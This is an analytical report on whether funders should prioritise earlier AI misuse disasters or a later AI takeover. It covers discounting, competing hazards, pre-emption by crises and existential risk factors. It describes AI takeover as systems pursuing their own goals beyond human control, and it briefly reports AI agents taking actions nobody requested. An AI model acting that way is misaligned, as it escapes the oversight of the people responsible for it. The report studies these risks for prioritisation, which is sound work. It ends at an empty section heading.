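# Earlier or Larger: How Arrival Time Should Affect Priorities Among AI Risks

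## What does it mean to rank AI risks by when they arrive?

Governments, companies and charities that try to make artificial intelligence (AI) safer must divide limited money and staff among several dangers. Many of these dangers fall into two kinds. Misuse is harm from people using AI for bad ends, such as criminals having an AI system find and exploit flaws in hospital software, or a terrorist getting its help to make a virus more contagious. Misalignment is harm from an AI that pursues aims its developers did not intend. The outcome people fear most from misalignment is a takeover. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, speaking at the annual Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026, defined a takeover as a situation in which AI systems pursue goals and "call the shots", and anyone who wanted to stop them would be about as effective as a private citizen trying to stop the US military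 (recorded in Wells, 2026, *Driverless*).

Many people expect a serious AI-assisted cyberattack or pandemic to come some years before a takeover, and expect a takeover to do more damage. A funder with one grant to give then has to choose between the earlier danger and the more damaging one. From here on, the *early risk* is whichever of two dangers people expect sooner, and the *late risk* is the other.

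The *expected loss* from a disaster is its probability multiplied by the size of the loss. In an invented case, an engineered pandemic has a 20% chance of happening and would kill one million people, while a later disaster has a 10% chance and would kill ten million. The expected losses are 200,000 and one million deaths. To decide where to put the grant, the funder also needs to know the *marginal value of work*, which is the reduction in expected loss from one more unit of work or money. If the grant would cut the chance of the pandemic by one percentage point, it would save 10,000 lives in expectation. If it would cut the chance of the later disaster by only 0.05 percentage points, it would save 5,000. The grant would therefore do twice as much good against the pandemic, even though the later disaster has five times the expected loss.

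What a disaster leaves behind also matters. A *recoverable crisis* is a disaster, however bad, after which society continues and still faces later risks. Most cyberattacks and pandemics would be recoverable crises. A *terminal event*, such as human extinction, is a catastrophe after which no later risk matters because nothing is left to lose. An *existential catastrophe* ends humanity or permanently destroys most of its potential. This is slightly broader than extinction, since it includes a takeover that leaves people alive but permanently without power over their future.

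### Earliest, largest, or neither

The simplest rule is to deal with the earliest danger first. In public debate it often appears as a complaint about attention, as in a 2023 *Nature* editorial headlined "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), which is partly a reply to the editorial, argues that people can care about both kinds of risk, that good regulation has to deal with both, and that the editorial ignores what a risk of extinction would mean for how society divides its time and resources. The editorial also conflates timing with probability. Its contrast between existential risks and "actual risks" is a judgement that the later danger is improbable or imaginary. Someone who believes that should give the danger a low probability, which lowers its expected loss regardless of when it would arrive.

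A different rule is to deal with the largest danger first. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord defined an existential risk as one that threatens the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) recounts his estimate of a one in ten chance of existential catastrophe from unaligned AI in the coming century, among the largest contributions to the total risk. If the loss includes every generation that would otherwise have lived, it is far greater than the toll of almost any recoverable crisis, and a delay of ten years makes little difference. The weakness of this rule, as the grant example showed, is that a problem can be enormous even when another million dollars would do very little to reduce it.

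Ord himself did not rank by size alone. In chapter 6 of the same book he argued for giving extra priority to risks that are "soon, sudden, and sharp". Sudden risks leave the public and policymakers little time to react. Sharp ones are unlikely to send warning shots, meaning smaller disasters of the same kind that wake people up beforehand. For "soon" he gave three reasons:

- People can deal with a later risk later, but nobody will get another chance at one that strikes soon.
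- Later risks will probably attract more resources, as humanity grows more powerful and more people notice the danger, so they are less neglected.
- It is easier to see what to do about a danger that is close, and work on a distant one is more likely to miss its target.

Ord was comparing existential risks with one another, so the losses were roughly equal and the date could act as a tie-breaker. The losses from an early cyberattack and a later takeover would be far from equal. His other two tests may well favor prioritizing the takeover, because cyberattacks come in all sizes and give plenty of warning, while a takeover might be both sudden and sharp. Ord didn't say how to weigh the three tests against each other, so a reader who cares most about warning shots and a reader who cares most about dates can both cite him.

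A shorter statement of the case, *Timing of existential risk mitigation*, gives two of the same reasons for near-term work (we are short-sighted about future risks, and only we can act now) but weighs them against the possibility that later risks might be larger. Its argument originally compared early and late versions of the same risk. For instance, severe climate damage within the next decade would probably come from unforeseen feedbacks rather than accumulated industrial emissions, and would call for different work than later damage would. The two reasons also apply to a comparison between different risks, but only if we assume that the same people and money could be useful against either one.

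All three of Ord's reasons for "soon" concern how much work a problem will get from others and how much good the work will do, not the date itself. That suggests a third view, on which the date matters only through other factors. This view usually comes up in connection with a framework that people in the effective altruism movement use to compare problems, which multiplies importance, tractability and neglectedness to estimate the good done per extra person or dollar. In the forum discussion *Should we consider urgency as a factor of cause*, one contributor asked whether urgency should be a fourth term. Another replied that it works better as a rule of thumb for finding promising problems. The three existing terms already multiply out to good done per unit of resources, so adding a fourth would make the units wrong unless someone redefined one of the others.

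Supporters of this view disagree about where urgency belongs. In *Urgency in the ITN framework*, one participant would count it under importance. Another prefers tractability, because some problems are easy to solve only for a limited time. For example, it is easier to stop octopus farming while the industry is young than ten years later, when it is established. The most useful suggestion there is to count urgency under neglectedness, provided that neglectedness includes the work others will do in future as well as the work they do today, because a distant problem may look neglected now but have many people working on it by the time it matters. This version is useful for comparing AI risks, so *neglectedness* here means how little work a problem will receive from everyone before a solution is needed.

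In an example from the first discussion, a student has a quiz on Monday worth 10% of her grade and a test on Friday worth 20%, on entirely different material. She has enough time between Monday and Friday to prepare well for the test, so spending an extra day on it before Monday would raise her test score by less than half as much as spending that day on the quiz would raise her quiz score. She should therefore study for the quiz first. The early date doesn't make the quiz more important, since it would still be worth 10% if the teacher moved it to Wednesday. The date determines what she should study on Sunday only because she has spare days later in the week. If she didn't have those days, or if preparing for the test took the whole week, she would no longer have this reason to study for the quiz first.

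### What the date does to the sum

The view that dates work only through other factors has a simple mathematical core. Take two disasters that are both recoverable and independent of each other, so that neither changes the chance or the cost of the other. The early one has probability p₁ and loss L₁, the late one p₂ and L₂. Either can happen alone, or both can happen, and the expected total is

p₁(1 − p₂)L₁ + (1 − p₁)p₂L₂ + p₁p₂(L₁ + L₂) = p₁L₁ + p₂L₂.

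The cross terms cancel and the expected losses add. In the invented case above, the total is 1.2 million deaths whether the disasters are one year apart or thirty. Work that lowers p₁ by a percentage point saves a hundredth of L₁, and the same holds for p₂ and L₂, so the value of the work doesn't depend on the dates. Anyone who thinks the date should count has to say which assumption fails. The early disaster may be terminal, it may weaken society's defences against the late one, or work done now may be worth more against one than against the other.

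There is one way to put the date back without touching those assumptions, which is to discount later losses. At a discount rate of r a year, a loss T years further off counts for 1/(1 + r) to the power T of its full size. If the late loss is k times as large as the early one, the two count equally when (1 + r) to the power T equals k. For a loss ten times larger and ten years later, r is the tenth root of ten minus one, or about 26% a year. Only above that rate does the early loss outweigh the late one, assuming the two are equally likely. Other combinations give these thresholds:

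| Late loss compared with early loss | 3 years later | 10 years later | 30 years later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times as large | 26% | 7% | 2% |
| 10 times as large | 115% | 26% | 8% |
| 100 times as large | 364% | 58% | 17% |

Few people who think about public policy use discount rates like those in the table's lower rows. In *Philosophers and economists agree on climate policy paths but for different reasons*, Nesje, Drupp and colleagues (2023) asked experts what rate governments should apply to costs and benefits more than a century away. The median answer was 2.4% among philosophers and 2.0% among economists. At 2%, a loss that is ten times larger and comes ten years later counts as 8.2 times larger. Even at 7%, a rate the first Trump administration used when it recalculated the cost of carbon emissions, it counts as about five times larger.

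In the standard formula, most of that 2% reflects the expectation that later generations will be richer, so an extra dollar will mean less to them. This is a fair reason to discount money but a poor one to discount deaths, and people might well be poorer after a catastrophe. The other part of the rate, which economists call pure time preference, gives less weight to well-being merely because it comes later. The median answer for this part was 0.5% among economists and 0.075% among philosophers, though the philosophers' figure rests on only 14 answers because many of them declined to reduce the question to numbers.

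The philosophers' main objection is impartiality. Curing a headache does the same good in one year as in another, and one respondent in the survey wrote that time "has no moral significance in itself". Denying this at the table's threshold of 26% a year would mean counting one death today as much as ten deaths in ten years, about a hundred in twenty and about 100,000 in fifty. Some philosophers defend a modest preference for the present, on the ground that people are permitted to care more for those near and dear to them. That argument has some force over a century but little over a decade, because most of the people who would die in a disaster ten years from now are already alive, and many of them are our friends and children.

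One economist in the survey would set the rate of pure time preference at about 0.2% to allow for catastrophic risk. This is a sounder reason for discounting later losses, since people may not be around to suffer them. For AI, the right rate could be much higher than 0.2%.

### Does misuse really come first?

This report has so far treated a cyberattack or pandemic as the early risk and an AI takeover as the late one. The argument for this order is that AI becomes useful for deliberate harm well before it becomes dangerous by itself. To be misused, an AI only has to be useful, because a human supplies the bad intention. An image generator or a program that predicts protein structures can already help someone do harm, though neither has any aims worth worrying about. Misalignment becomes serious only when AI systems produce plans and work that people can no longer thoroughly check, which requires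 much more capability.

The argument is convincing for small and medium-sized harms but much weaker for extreme ones. If someone told every new model to become superintelligent and destroy humanity, the first model able to do it would be very close in ability to one that could take over without instructions, so the gap between the two dates might be short. How much earlier misuse arrives therefore depends on how severe it must be to count.

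The record on misuse fits this. In November 2025 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reported that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used its coding tool to attack about thirty organisations. The AI did 80 to 90% of the work, and a small number of the intrusions succeeded. So AI-assisted cyberattacks have already arrived, in a form that society recovers from easily. The evidence on biology is less direct. In May 2025 Anthropic put stricter safeguards on Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model would help people with basic technical training to make biological or other weapons of mass destruction. That precaution was about what a model might make possible, so it can't be used to date an attack.

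Meanwhile, some estimates now put a high risk of AI takeover within a few years. Christiano opened the Hinton Lectures by saying that he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". In an interview published a few days later, *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he said the risk over the next year was more like 10% than 1%, and significantly above 10% if developers went ahead at full speed without precautions that slowed them down. He also gave about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence (AI much better than humans at almost everything) within a year on the current path. *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50%* (EconoTimes, 2026) reported the figure in its title as conditional on AI labs failing to take proactive steps. These estimates are compatible because they assume different conditions. A steady 10% a year would come to 27% over three years, and reaching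 50% takes about 21% a year, which is in line with what he said about full speed.

Christiano is about as well placed to make these estimates as anyone outside the labs' own research teams. He helped invent the standard method of training AI from human feedback, ran AI safety at the US government's AI Safety Institute, and had just joined OpenAI's board, though he was speaking for himself. But there were fewer independent judgements behind that month's alarming headlines than the number of headlines suggested. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, reported Christiano's estimate, along with his view that the labs should stop work on better algorithms "right now". The mathematician Olle Häggström wrote that huge changes may come within months rather than years, but Häggström (2026), in *Timelines are getting crazy short*, also said that the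 Christiano interview had pushed him further towards that view, and noted that Christiano himself calls the dates highly uncertain. Geoffrey Hinton, the AI pioneer for whom the lectures are named, is a more independent source, and Field (2026), in *'Sock puppets'*, reported a similar warning from him at the same event.

The 10% figure raises a problem for the usual order even for readers who don't accept it. If a pandemic or cyberattack that kills millions has a 5% chance each year (an invented figure), takeover has a 10% chance, and both rates stay constant, the chance that takeover comes first is about two in three. With takeover at 1% a year, the chance that it comes first is about one in six. The possible arrival dates overlap in both cases, and which danger counts as the "early risk" depends on the yearly chance of takeover. Well-informed people's estimates of that chance differ by a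 factor of ten or more.

Lesser misuse comes before takeover, since it is already happening. But misuse disasters large enough to compete with takeover for a funder's grant may not come first, so ranking risks by arrival may not favour work on them. Ord's first reason for favouring earlier risks, that people can deal with later ones later, also assumes that they will still be able to. A funder who gives real weight to a takeover within one to three years cannot put off work on it the way a student puts off studying for Friday's test.

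## What if the first disaster prevents the second?

The expected losses from two disasters can be added together only if people are still there to suffer the second. *Pre-emption* means that an early event prevents a later one from happening or from mattering. A pandemic that killed everyone would pre-empt an AI takeover completely, since nobody would be left to lose power. A pandemic that most people survived could also pre-empt a takeover if it led governments to stop AI development permanently.

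### When both risks are terminal

Suppose that a pandemic and a takeover would each be terminal events. The pandemic comes first, with probability p. If people survive it, they face the takeover, with probability q. They get through both with probability

(1 − p)(1 − q),

which would be the same if the takeover came first. With p at 10% and q at 30%, this is 0.9 × 0.7, or 63%.

A grant that cuts the pandemic risk by one percentage point raises survival to 0.91 × 0.7 = 63.7%. A grant that cuts the takeover risk by one point raises it to 0.9 × 0.71 = 63.9%. The gains are 0.7 and 0.9 points, so the later risk is the better target. Out of a hundred worlds, a one-point cut in the pandemic risk rescues one, but that world still has a 30% chance of a takeover. A one-point cut in the takeover risk rescues one in a hundred of the 90 worlds that get past the pandemic. People have to survive both disasters,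 so the pandemic doesn't deserve priority just because it comes first.

The pandemic is less likely, but the loss would be just as large, because we would lose everything in either case. Even a small chance of an outcome with no recovery can account for most of the expected loss. The hypothetical pandemic in the previous section had a 20% chance of happening and an expected loss of 200,000 deaths. If one in a hundred such pandemics killed all eight billion people instead, that possibility alone would add 16 million expected deaths. A funder who treats all pandemic work as protection against moderate, recoverable harm would miss nearly all of its value.

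The order does matter for the years between the two disasters. If the pandemic would strike now and the takeover in eight years, people saved from the pandemic get those eight years whether or not the takeover happens. Suppose someone cares only about people alive today, who would live another 40 years on average if neither disaster happened. Cutting the pandemic risk by one percentage point then gives each person 0.01 × (8 + 0.7 × 32), or 0.304 years in expectation. Cutting the takeover risk by the same amount gives 0.01 × 0.9 × 32, or 0.288 years, which is slightly less. In general, reducing the earlier risk gives more years when the gap between the two dates is longer than (q − p) times the years people would enjoy after the later date. For anyone who counts future generations, those years could run into the millions, so an eight-year gap hardly matters.

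### Dividing a budget between terminal risks

Real projects differ in how much they cut a risk. Elga, Zhu and Griffiths (2025), in *People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks*, worked out how to divide a fixed budget among several independent terminal risks. Each risk has a baseline chance of survival, s, and an *addressability*, a, which is how much that chance would rise if the whole budget went to it. The chance of surviving every risk is the product of the separate chances, so raising one of them from s to s + a multiplies the whole product by 1 + a/s. The first dollar should therefore go to the risk with the lowest ratio of s to a. Spending on that risk raises its ratio, and once it equals the next lowest, the money should go to both risks in amounts that keep their ratios equal.

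In one of their examples, people have a 4% chance of surviving one catastrophe and a 40% chance of surviving another, so the chance of surviving both is 1.6%. Raising the 4% to 9% lifts overall survival to 3.6%. Raising the 40% to 80% lifts it to only 3.2%, although the improvement is 40 percentage points instead of five. In the example of the pandemic and the takeover, the survival chances are 90% and 70%. Under the rule, which doesn't depend on when either disaster would arrive, a dollar spent against the pandemic has to reduce its risk by 29% more than a dollar spent against the takeover does to be equally useful.

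To test whether people follow this rule, the researchers asked American adults recruited online to imagine running an organisation that works to reduce existential risk. Each participant divided a hypothetical $100 million among three disasters, knowing the probability of each one and how much spending the full budget on it would reduce that probability. They did this for six problems drawn from a set of 120. The first experiment had 783 participants. The second described the same problems in terms of survival instead of disaster. In that experiment, 797 people saw the survival chances, and another 492 saw both those chances and the factor by which full funding would multiply each one.

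The participants spread their money too evenly and gave too little to the disasters that people were least likely to survive. In a simple model that the researchers fitted to the first experiment, participants gave addressability about four-fifths of the ideal weight, but gave the chance of survival only about a quarter. The new wording didn't help, and neither did supplying the multiplying factor, which confused many people. In the group that received it, 59% failed an attention check, compared with about a third of the others. Elga and colleagues suggest showing decision-makers complete spending plans, each labelled with its estimated reduction in the total risk, so that nobody has to judge the projects one by one.

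None of the disasters in the experiment had a date, so it couldn't test whether people favour imminent dangers regardless of their probability, a possibility the researchers mention. The participants were members of the public. In the experiment, every extra dollar did as much good as the one before, which is rarely true in practice.

The mistake may not matter much at realistic probabilities. A commenter in an online discussion of the paper objected that the effect is small if every risk is below about 10%, and Elga agreed. He calculated that with survival chances of 90% and 99%, a small improvement to the lower one does only 10% more good than the same improvement to the higher one. At 80% and 99%, the advantage is about 24%. The cost-effectiveness of two projects can easily differ by a factor of ten, and in that case a funder should spend most of their time estimating addressability. The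 product matters more to people who think a takeover is likely. If q were 90% instead of 30%, cutting the pandemic risk by one percentage point would raise the chance of survival by only 0.1 points.

### When the dates overlap

In these examples the pandemic comes before the takeover, but the possible dates overlap, as the previous section showed. Medical statisticians have a similar problem when several diseases could kill the same patient, because someone cured of cancer may still die of heart disease. They call these diseases competing risks, or *competing hazards*.

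Suppose that over the next ten years a terminal pandemic has a constant rate of 1% a year and a takeover has a rate of 3%. The chance of surviving the decade is e to the power −0.4, or 67.0%, so the total risk is 33.0%. Pandemics cause a quarter of this, about 8.2 points. If better vaccines and air filters made a terminal pandemic impossible, the total risk would be 1 − e to the power −0.3, or 25.9%. This is a drop of only about 7 points, because in some cases where a pandemic is prevented, a takeover happens later in the decade.

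Over longer periods, more of the benefit disappears in this way:

| Period | Total risk | Risk that pandemics cause | Fall in total risk if pandemics were impossible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 33% | 8 points | 7 points |
| 30 years | 70% | 17 points | 11 points |
| 50 years | 86% | 22 points | 9 points |

Over fifty years, then, a funder who counted the worlds destroyed by pandemics would overstate the value of preventing pandemics by a factor of more than two. The same correction applies to takeover. Takeover causes 24.7 percentage points of the ten-year risk, but making it impossible would lower that risk by only 23.5 points.

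Solving both problems would remove all 33.0 points, about 2.5 more than the sum of the separate gains. Each success makes the other more valuable. If other people had already made takeover impossible, preventing pandemics would be worth 9.5 points, not 7. A funder who expects the rest of the world to do well against takeover therefore has more reason to work on pandemics, even aside from takeover then needing less of the funder's money.

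### Could a recoverable disaster stop AI?

A recoverable pandemic or cyberattack could still prevent an AI takeover by turning governments or the public against AI. The usual precedent is nuclear power. A 2025 Just Security article warned that a single large AI disaster in cybersecurity, infrastructure or biotechnology could stall AI, just as the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl derailed the nuclear industry.

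Construction figures seem to support the comparison. According to Visualizing Energy's *Global nuclear reactor construction starts and duration, 1949-2023*, work began on about 19 reactors a year from the mid-1960s to the early 1980s, and the number fell to the low single digits in the 1990s and early 2000s. A slump that long in AI would postpone a takeover by decades. But the same source also attributes the slump to rising costs, new regulation, cheaper solar and wind power and the dispute over waste. In the United States, reactor orders collapsed before the Three Mile Island accident of March 1979. Green's *Did Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima kill nuclear power?* quotes the energy analyst Amory Lovins, who said orders had fallen from 41 in 1973 to zero in 1978. Accidents may finish off an industry that has already lost its customers, but AI companies still have customers.

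Research on dangerous viruses is a less encouraging precedent. *Will there be warning shots?*, from the website accompanying Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, considers gain-of-function research, in which scientists make viruses more lethal or more contagious. COVID killed millions of people, and researchers still dispute whether it escaped from a laboratory. That possibility didn't end the riskiest experiments, which in August 2025 were continuing around the world with few restrictions. But the website also notes that after the September 11 attacks, the US government overthrew the government of Iraq, which had little to do with the attacks, because some officials already wanted to. A disaster caused by a fairly weak AI might similarly lead to a ban on superintelligence, provided that officials had prepared one beforehand.

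The disasters that people expect first seem poorly suited to stopping AI. *Warning shots for AI existential risk*, a 2026 analysis, sets out conditions a disaster would have to meet to do so, including that it shocks people, that they blame AI for it, and that they respond by wanting less AI. A pandemic would shock people, but they might never learn that AI had helped to cause it. Scientists still disagree about where the 1918 flu began, and a virus designed with AI might carry no sign of it. The AI company might not have kept a record of the conversation, or might prefer to conceal it. People would probably also want AI to help design vaccines and monitor the spread of disease, so the pandemic could become an argument for building it faster.

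Investigators can trace a cyberattack to AI more easily than a pandemic, because an automated attacker works faster than a human could. But people have been hearing about such attacks for years, and if the attacks increase gradually, there is no single moment to react to. When Anthropic disclosed the 2025 attacks that used its coding tool, it argued that the same abilities make its models essential for defence. That argument might persuade fewer people if attacks kept cutting off water or electricity. The people behind this analysis want governments to halt AI development now rather than wait for a disaster, so they have some reason to stress how a disaster could fail to persuade anyone. Still, their point about blame seems hard to answer for pandemics, though less so for cyberattacks.

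Competition between countries is another obstacle. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models two countries racing to build AI that can do all human mental work, where "preemption" means deploying it before the rival does. Let V be the value of such a system, π the chance that it is safe, D the cost of a catastrophe and I the cost of deployment. In the simplest case, where the winner takes everything, a country that deploys first expects πV − (1 − π)D − I. A country that waits expects −(1 − π)D, because it wins nothing and still suffers any catastrophe its rival causes. Deploying is better whenever πV is greater than I. This condition does not depend on D, so a disaster would not slow either country down if all it did was convince both governments that a catastrophe would be worse than they had thought.

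A disaster could still slow this race by making AI look less safe. If both governments halved their estimate of π, the system would have to be worth twice as much to justify deploying it. But doubling a low threshold won't deter many governments when the prize is domination of the world economy. The cancellation depends on the assumption that the rival will deploy whatever happens. A treaty that both sides could verify would remove that assumption, so the response to a disaster matters more than how much it frightens people.

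### How long would a halt last?

So far, pauses in AI development have been short. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Governments Frozen in the AI Headlights*, wrote in September that OpenAI had paused training for a second time since July, after many incidents in which AI agents did things nobody had asked for. Governments were mostly debating and drafting. That month major developers backed a call by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, to slow the most advanced work, but White, in *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development*, wrote that policymakers were struggling to agree. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026), Amodei has since proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one. The White House adviser David Sacks called the plan regulatory capture, meaning it would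 let the leading companies write rules in their own favour.

These pauses would not prevent a takeover. No AI disaster has yet killed large numbers of people, and one that did might produce a much stronger response. But even advocates of a global halt expect it to be temporary at first. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes an initial pause of months to years, which would give people time to find a more permanent solution.

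An early disaster may be more likely than a later one to produce an enforceable halt. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) argues that governments could lose the ability to restrain AI as advanced chips spread, better algorithms reduce the number of chips needed, and developers release dangerous models that nobody can recall. Barnett thinks governments may be unable to recognise the point of no return when it comes. A severe pandemic could also use up some of the remaining time by occupying governments for a year or two while the leading AI companies carried on almost as before.

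Forecasts of how likely a disaster is to stop AI are scarce. In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023), Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimated the chances that various events would keep AI from doing nearly all valuable work at human cost or less by 2043. They gave 30% each to regulation and war, 10% each to pandemics and to delays that AI itself might cause or recommend, and 5% to a severe economic depression. If these figures are right, the chance that at least one of these events does so is about 62%. The essay's headline forecast, a 0.4% chance of such AI by 2043, now looks far too low, so the estimates are best treated as an example of how to set out the problem. They also include events that only delay AI, which is a much weaker effect than pre-emption. A pandemic that moved the arrival of transformative AI from 2042 to 2045 would count, though it would postpone the danger of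 takeover by only three years.

### What pre-emption does to the value of work

Let p be the chance of an earlier pandemic and h the chance that such a pandemic would stop AI permanently. Work on takeover then loses a fraction p × h of its value. If p is 10% and h is 20%, the work keeps 98% of its value. If the pandemic were certain to stop AI permanently, the work would keep 90%. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders put the chance of derailment by a pandemic at 10%. Even if every such derailment were permanent, which is a very generous assumption, the work would still keep 90% of its value. It would lose half its value only if there were a 50% chance of an earlier event making it irrelevant.

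A temporary halt doesn't belong in this calculation, because the danger returns when the halt ends. Research done before the halt will still be useful then, and may be more useful if people built on it during the halt. So "something else might get us first" is a weak reason to neglect the late risk, even for someone who thinks a serious pandemic is quite likely.

The effect on the early risk is more troubling. If a recoverable pandemic would make a takeover less likely, preventing the pandemic removes that protection. Suppose that the pandemic would kill ten million people and the takeover all eight billion. A pandemic that lowered the chance of a takeover by more than an eighth of a percentage point would then prevent more deaths in expectation than it caused. With q at 30%, this happens when h is above about 0.4%. Taken literally, the calculation implies that a funder should not try to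 prevent the pandemic.

The calculation is a poor guide because it depends on a tiny effect that nobody can measure. If the pandemic instead raised the chance of a takeover by the same eighth of a point, for instance by persuading governments to build AI faster, preventing the pandemic would be worth twice as much as the ten million lives alone. A crisis could also raise or lower the risk through its effects on money and attention, which the next section discusses. Holly Elmore, who campaigns for a pause in AI development, writes in *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* that she will never hope for a disaster, since disasters are what she is trying to prevent. Her position also makes practical sense, because people who want AI development to stop can work for a halt without waiting for a disaster.

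### When many other risks remain

Cutting the pandemic risk by one percentage point raised the chance of survival by only 0.7 points because people still had to face a takeover. If they survive both, they will face other dangers. The philosopher David Thorstad considers such continuing risk in *High risk, low reward*, starting with a simple model in which each century of human life has the same value v and the same risk of extinction r. The expected value of the future is then v(1 − r)/r, which equals four centuries like ours if the risk is 20% a century and almost a thousand if it is 0.1%.

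Reducing this century's risk by one percentage point is worth 0.01 × v/r, which is half the value of a century if r is 2% but only a twentieth if r is 20%. On this model, the higher someone thinks the risk of extinction is, the less they should value each point of reduction, because whatever is saved will probably not last long.

*Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (Thorstad 2023) re-examines an estimate by Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie for work on pandemics. They considered spending $250 billion to reduce the risk of biological extinction by 1% of its current level. On their most favourable assumptions, this cost 12.5 cents for each year of life saved. That figure assumes that nothing else would drive humanity extinct for a million years. If the total risk of extinction is instead 20% a century, the cost rises to $50. If the spending also protects only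 the present century, the cost rises to $250, more than the roughly $100 that Thorstad estimates for the best global health charities.

The main reply is that the risk may not stay at 20%. Carl Sagan and Toby Ord, among others, have suggested that humanity is passing through an unusually dangerous period, or *time of perils*, and that the risk will fall sharply if people survive it. Thorstad accepts that this could restore most of the value of reducing risk, but only if the period is short and the risk afterwards is very low. He calculates the effect of cutting this century's risk by a tenth, from 20% to 18%, if the risk later falls to 0.1% a century. The cut is worth 16 centuries of human life if the dangerous period lasts two centuries, but less than half a century if it lasts twenty centuries.

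He compares two people who each have a 20% chance of dying every day. One will be safe after the weekend and should do almost anything to survive until then. The other will be safe only after a year, has practically no chance of surviving that long, and would do better to enjoy the time left.

Thorstad doubts that the risk will fall soon enough. New technologies created much of the present danger, and later ones may be even more powerful. Ord hopes that humanity will become wiser, but Thorstad thinks Ord doesn't explain in enough detail how this would happen or why it would reduce the risk so much. Leopold Aschenbrenner gives a more precise reason for optimism. In his economic model, societies spend more on safety as they grow richer, because they gain less from further consumption and have more to lose. But the model treats consumption as the source of the risk, whereas engineered viruses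 and AI become more dangerous mainly because technology improves.

AI may be the best reason to expect a short dangerous period. If people built a safe superintelligent system, it might help them control the other risks. If they managed to ban superintelligent systems permanently, the danger of takeover would also be mostly over. Thorstad leaves this argument aside in a footnote because it raises questions about AI that he couldn't settle in one paper. Christiano's estimates for the next few years fit a short dangerous period better than a long one, although a high risk in the next three years doesn't guarantee a low one later.

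A funder doesn't have to be confident that the risk will fall. In Thorstad's basic model, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth a tenth of a century. A funder who gives a 10% chance to the two-century version of the hypothesis and 90% to the basic model would value the same cut at 0.1 × 16 + 0.9 × 0.1, or about 1.7 centuries, which is 17 times the basic figure. Nearly all of that value comes from the possibility the funder considers unlikely. Thorstad's argument defeats this reply only if the chance of a short dangerous period is very small, and he hasn't shown that it is for AI.

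High remaining risk does not affect the choice between two terminal risks, because the dangers that come after both reduce the value of surviving either one by the same proportion. It does favour work on a recoverable crisis over work on a terminal one, because people saved by a vaccine next year benefit from the years that follow even if humanity has no long future. But even without counting the long future, the lives of the eight billion people alive today are at stake. A one-percentage-point cut in the chance of a takeover that would kill them all saves 80 million lives in expectation, while the same cut for a pandemic that would kill ten million saves 100,000.

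## Does an early crisis change the expected cost of a later existential failure?

That comparison of 80 million lives with 100,000 is based on the assumption that the pandemic and the takeover are unconnected. Someone who wants to deal with the earliest danger first may object that a society that has just been through a terrible pandemic will be worse at handling AI. The obvious reply is that if society survives the pandemic, a takeover is exactly as likely as before and would be exactly as bad.

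The reply is right only if the pandemic changes nothing that matters to the takeover. Let q be the chance of a takeover if no pandemic comes first, and L the loss it would cause. After a pandemic that society survives, these become q′ and L′. If the pandemic has probability p, the expected loss from a takeover, as seen from today, is

(1 − p)qL + pq′L′ = qL + p(q′L′ − qL).

If the pandemic changes neither the chance nor the size of the later loss, the bracket is zero and only qL remains. Otherwise, preventing the pandemic is worth the lives it would have taken plus q′L′ − qL, and that difference can be negative.

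If an early crisis changes the expected cost of a later existential catastrophe, it must do so almost entirely by changing the catastrophe's probability. A pandemic that killed ten million people would reduce the number who could later die in an AI takeover by only about an eighth of one per cent. Leaving aside crises that halt AI development altogether, the question is therefore whether a crisis makes a takeover more or less likely, either directly or by changing how much work people do to prevent one.

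### How a crisis could change the later risk

A severe pandemic would cost governments and charities a lot of money, some of which would probably come from AI safety budgets. A crisis would also occupy skilled people. Security engineers are scarce, and those repairing hospital networks after a cyberattack could otherwise be testing AI models for dangerous behaviour. In October 2026, several Australian government websites went offline for urgent repairs after researchers used AI to find flaws in a popular programming language. A month later, the government announced independent safety checks of AI models, and the head of the Australian Computer Society asked where the plan included the people to do this work, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

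Public attention and ministers' time are also limited. A badly handled crisis can discredit the institutions people would need later. It can also damage trust between states. If one government blames another for a cyberattack or a laboratory leak, the two will find it harder to agree on limits to AI, especially limits that each could verify only with the other's help.

All of these effects can also go the other way. A frightening crisis might bring money and recruits into AI safety and persuade governments to set up regulators. It might even improve relations between rivals. Within a year of the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the United States and the Soviet Union had set up a hotline and signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere.

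Ord uses the term *existential risk factor* for something that makes an existential catastrophe more likely, or leaves people less able to respond to one, without being one itself. The usual example is a war between great powers. It might not destroy humanity, but it could push the countries involved to develop or use weapons that would.

In *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen apply the idea to harms from AI systems that already exist or soon will. They argue that rivalry over AI could make states less willing to cooperate, even on matters unrelated to AI. It could also lead developers to skip safety precautions, raise the chance of armed conflict and draw resources away from work on existential risks. They also worry that technology companies have become hard for governments to regulate. When Australia proposed in 2021 to make online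 platforms pay for news, Facebook restricted Australian news outlets on its site and Google threatened to withdraw its search engine from the country. A government that struggles to make a company pay for news may find it even harder to stop one from training a dangerous model.

The argument gives good reason to think present harms could affect the later risk, but Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen offer it as a hypothesis and don't estimate the size of the effect. It applies better to lasting conditions than to sudden disasters. Rivalry between states can last for decades and make every later negotiation harder, whereas a cyberattack might be over in a week. Someone who accepts the argument therefore has more reason to work on rivalry than on whichever disaster is likely to come next.

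### What a change in the amount of work would do

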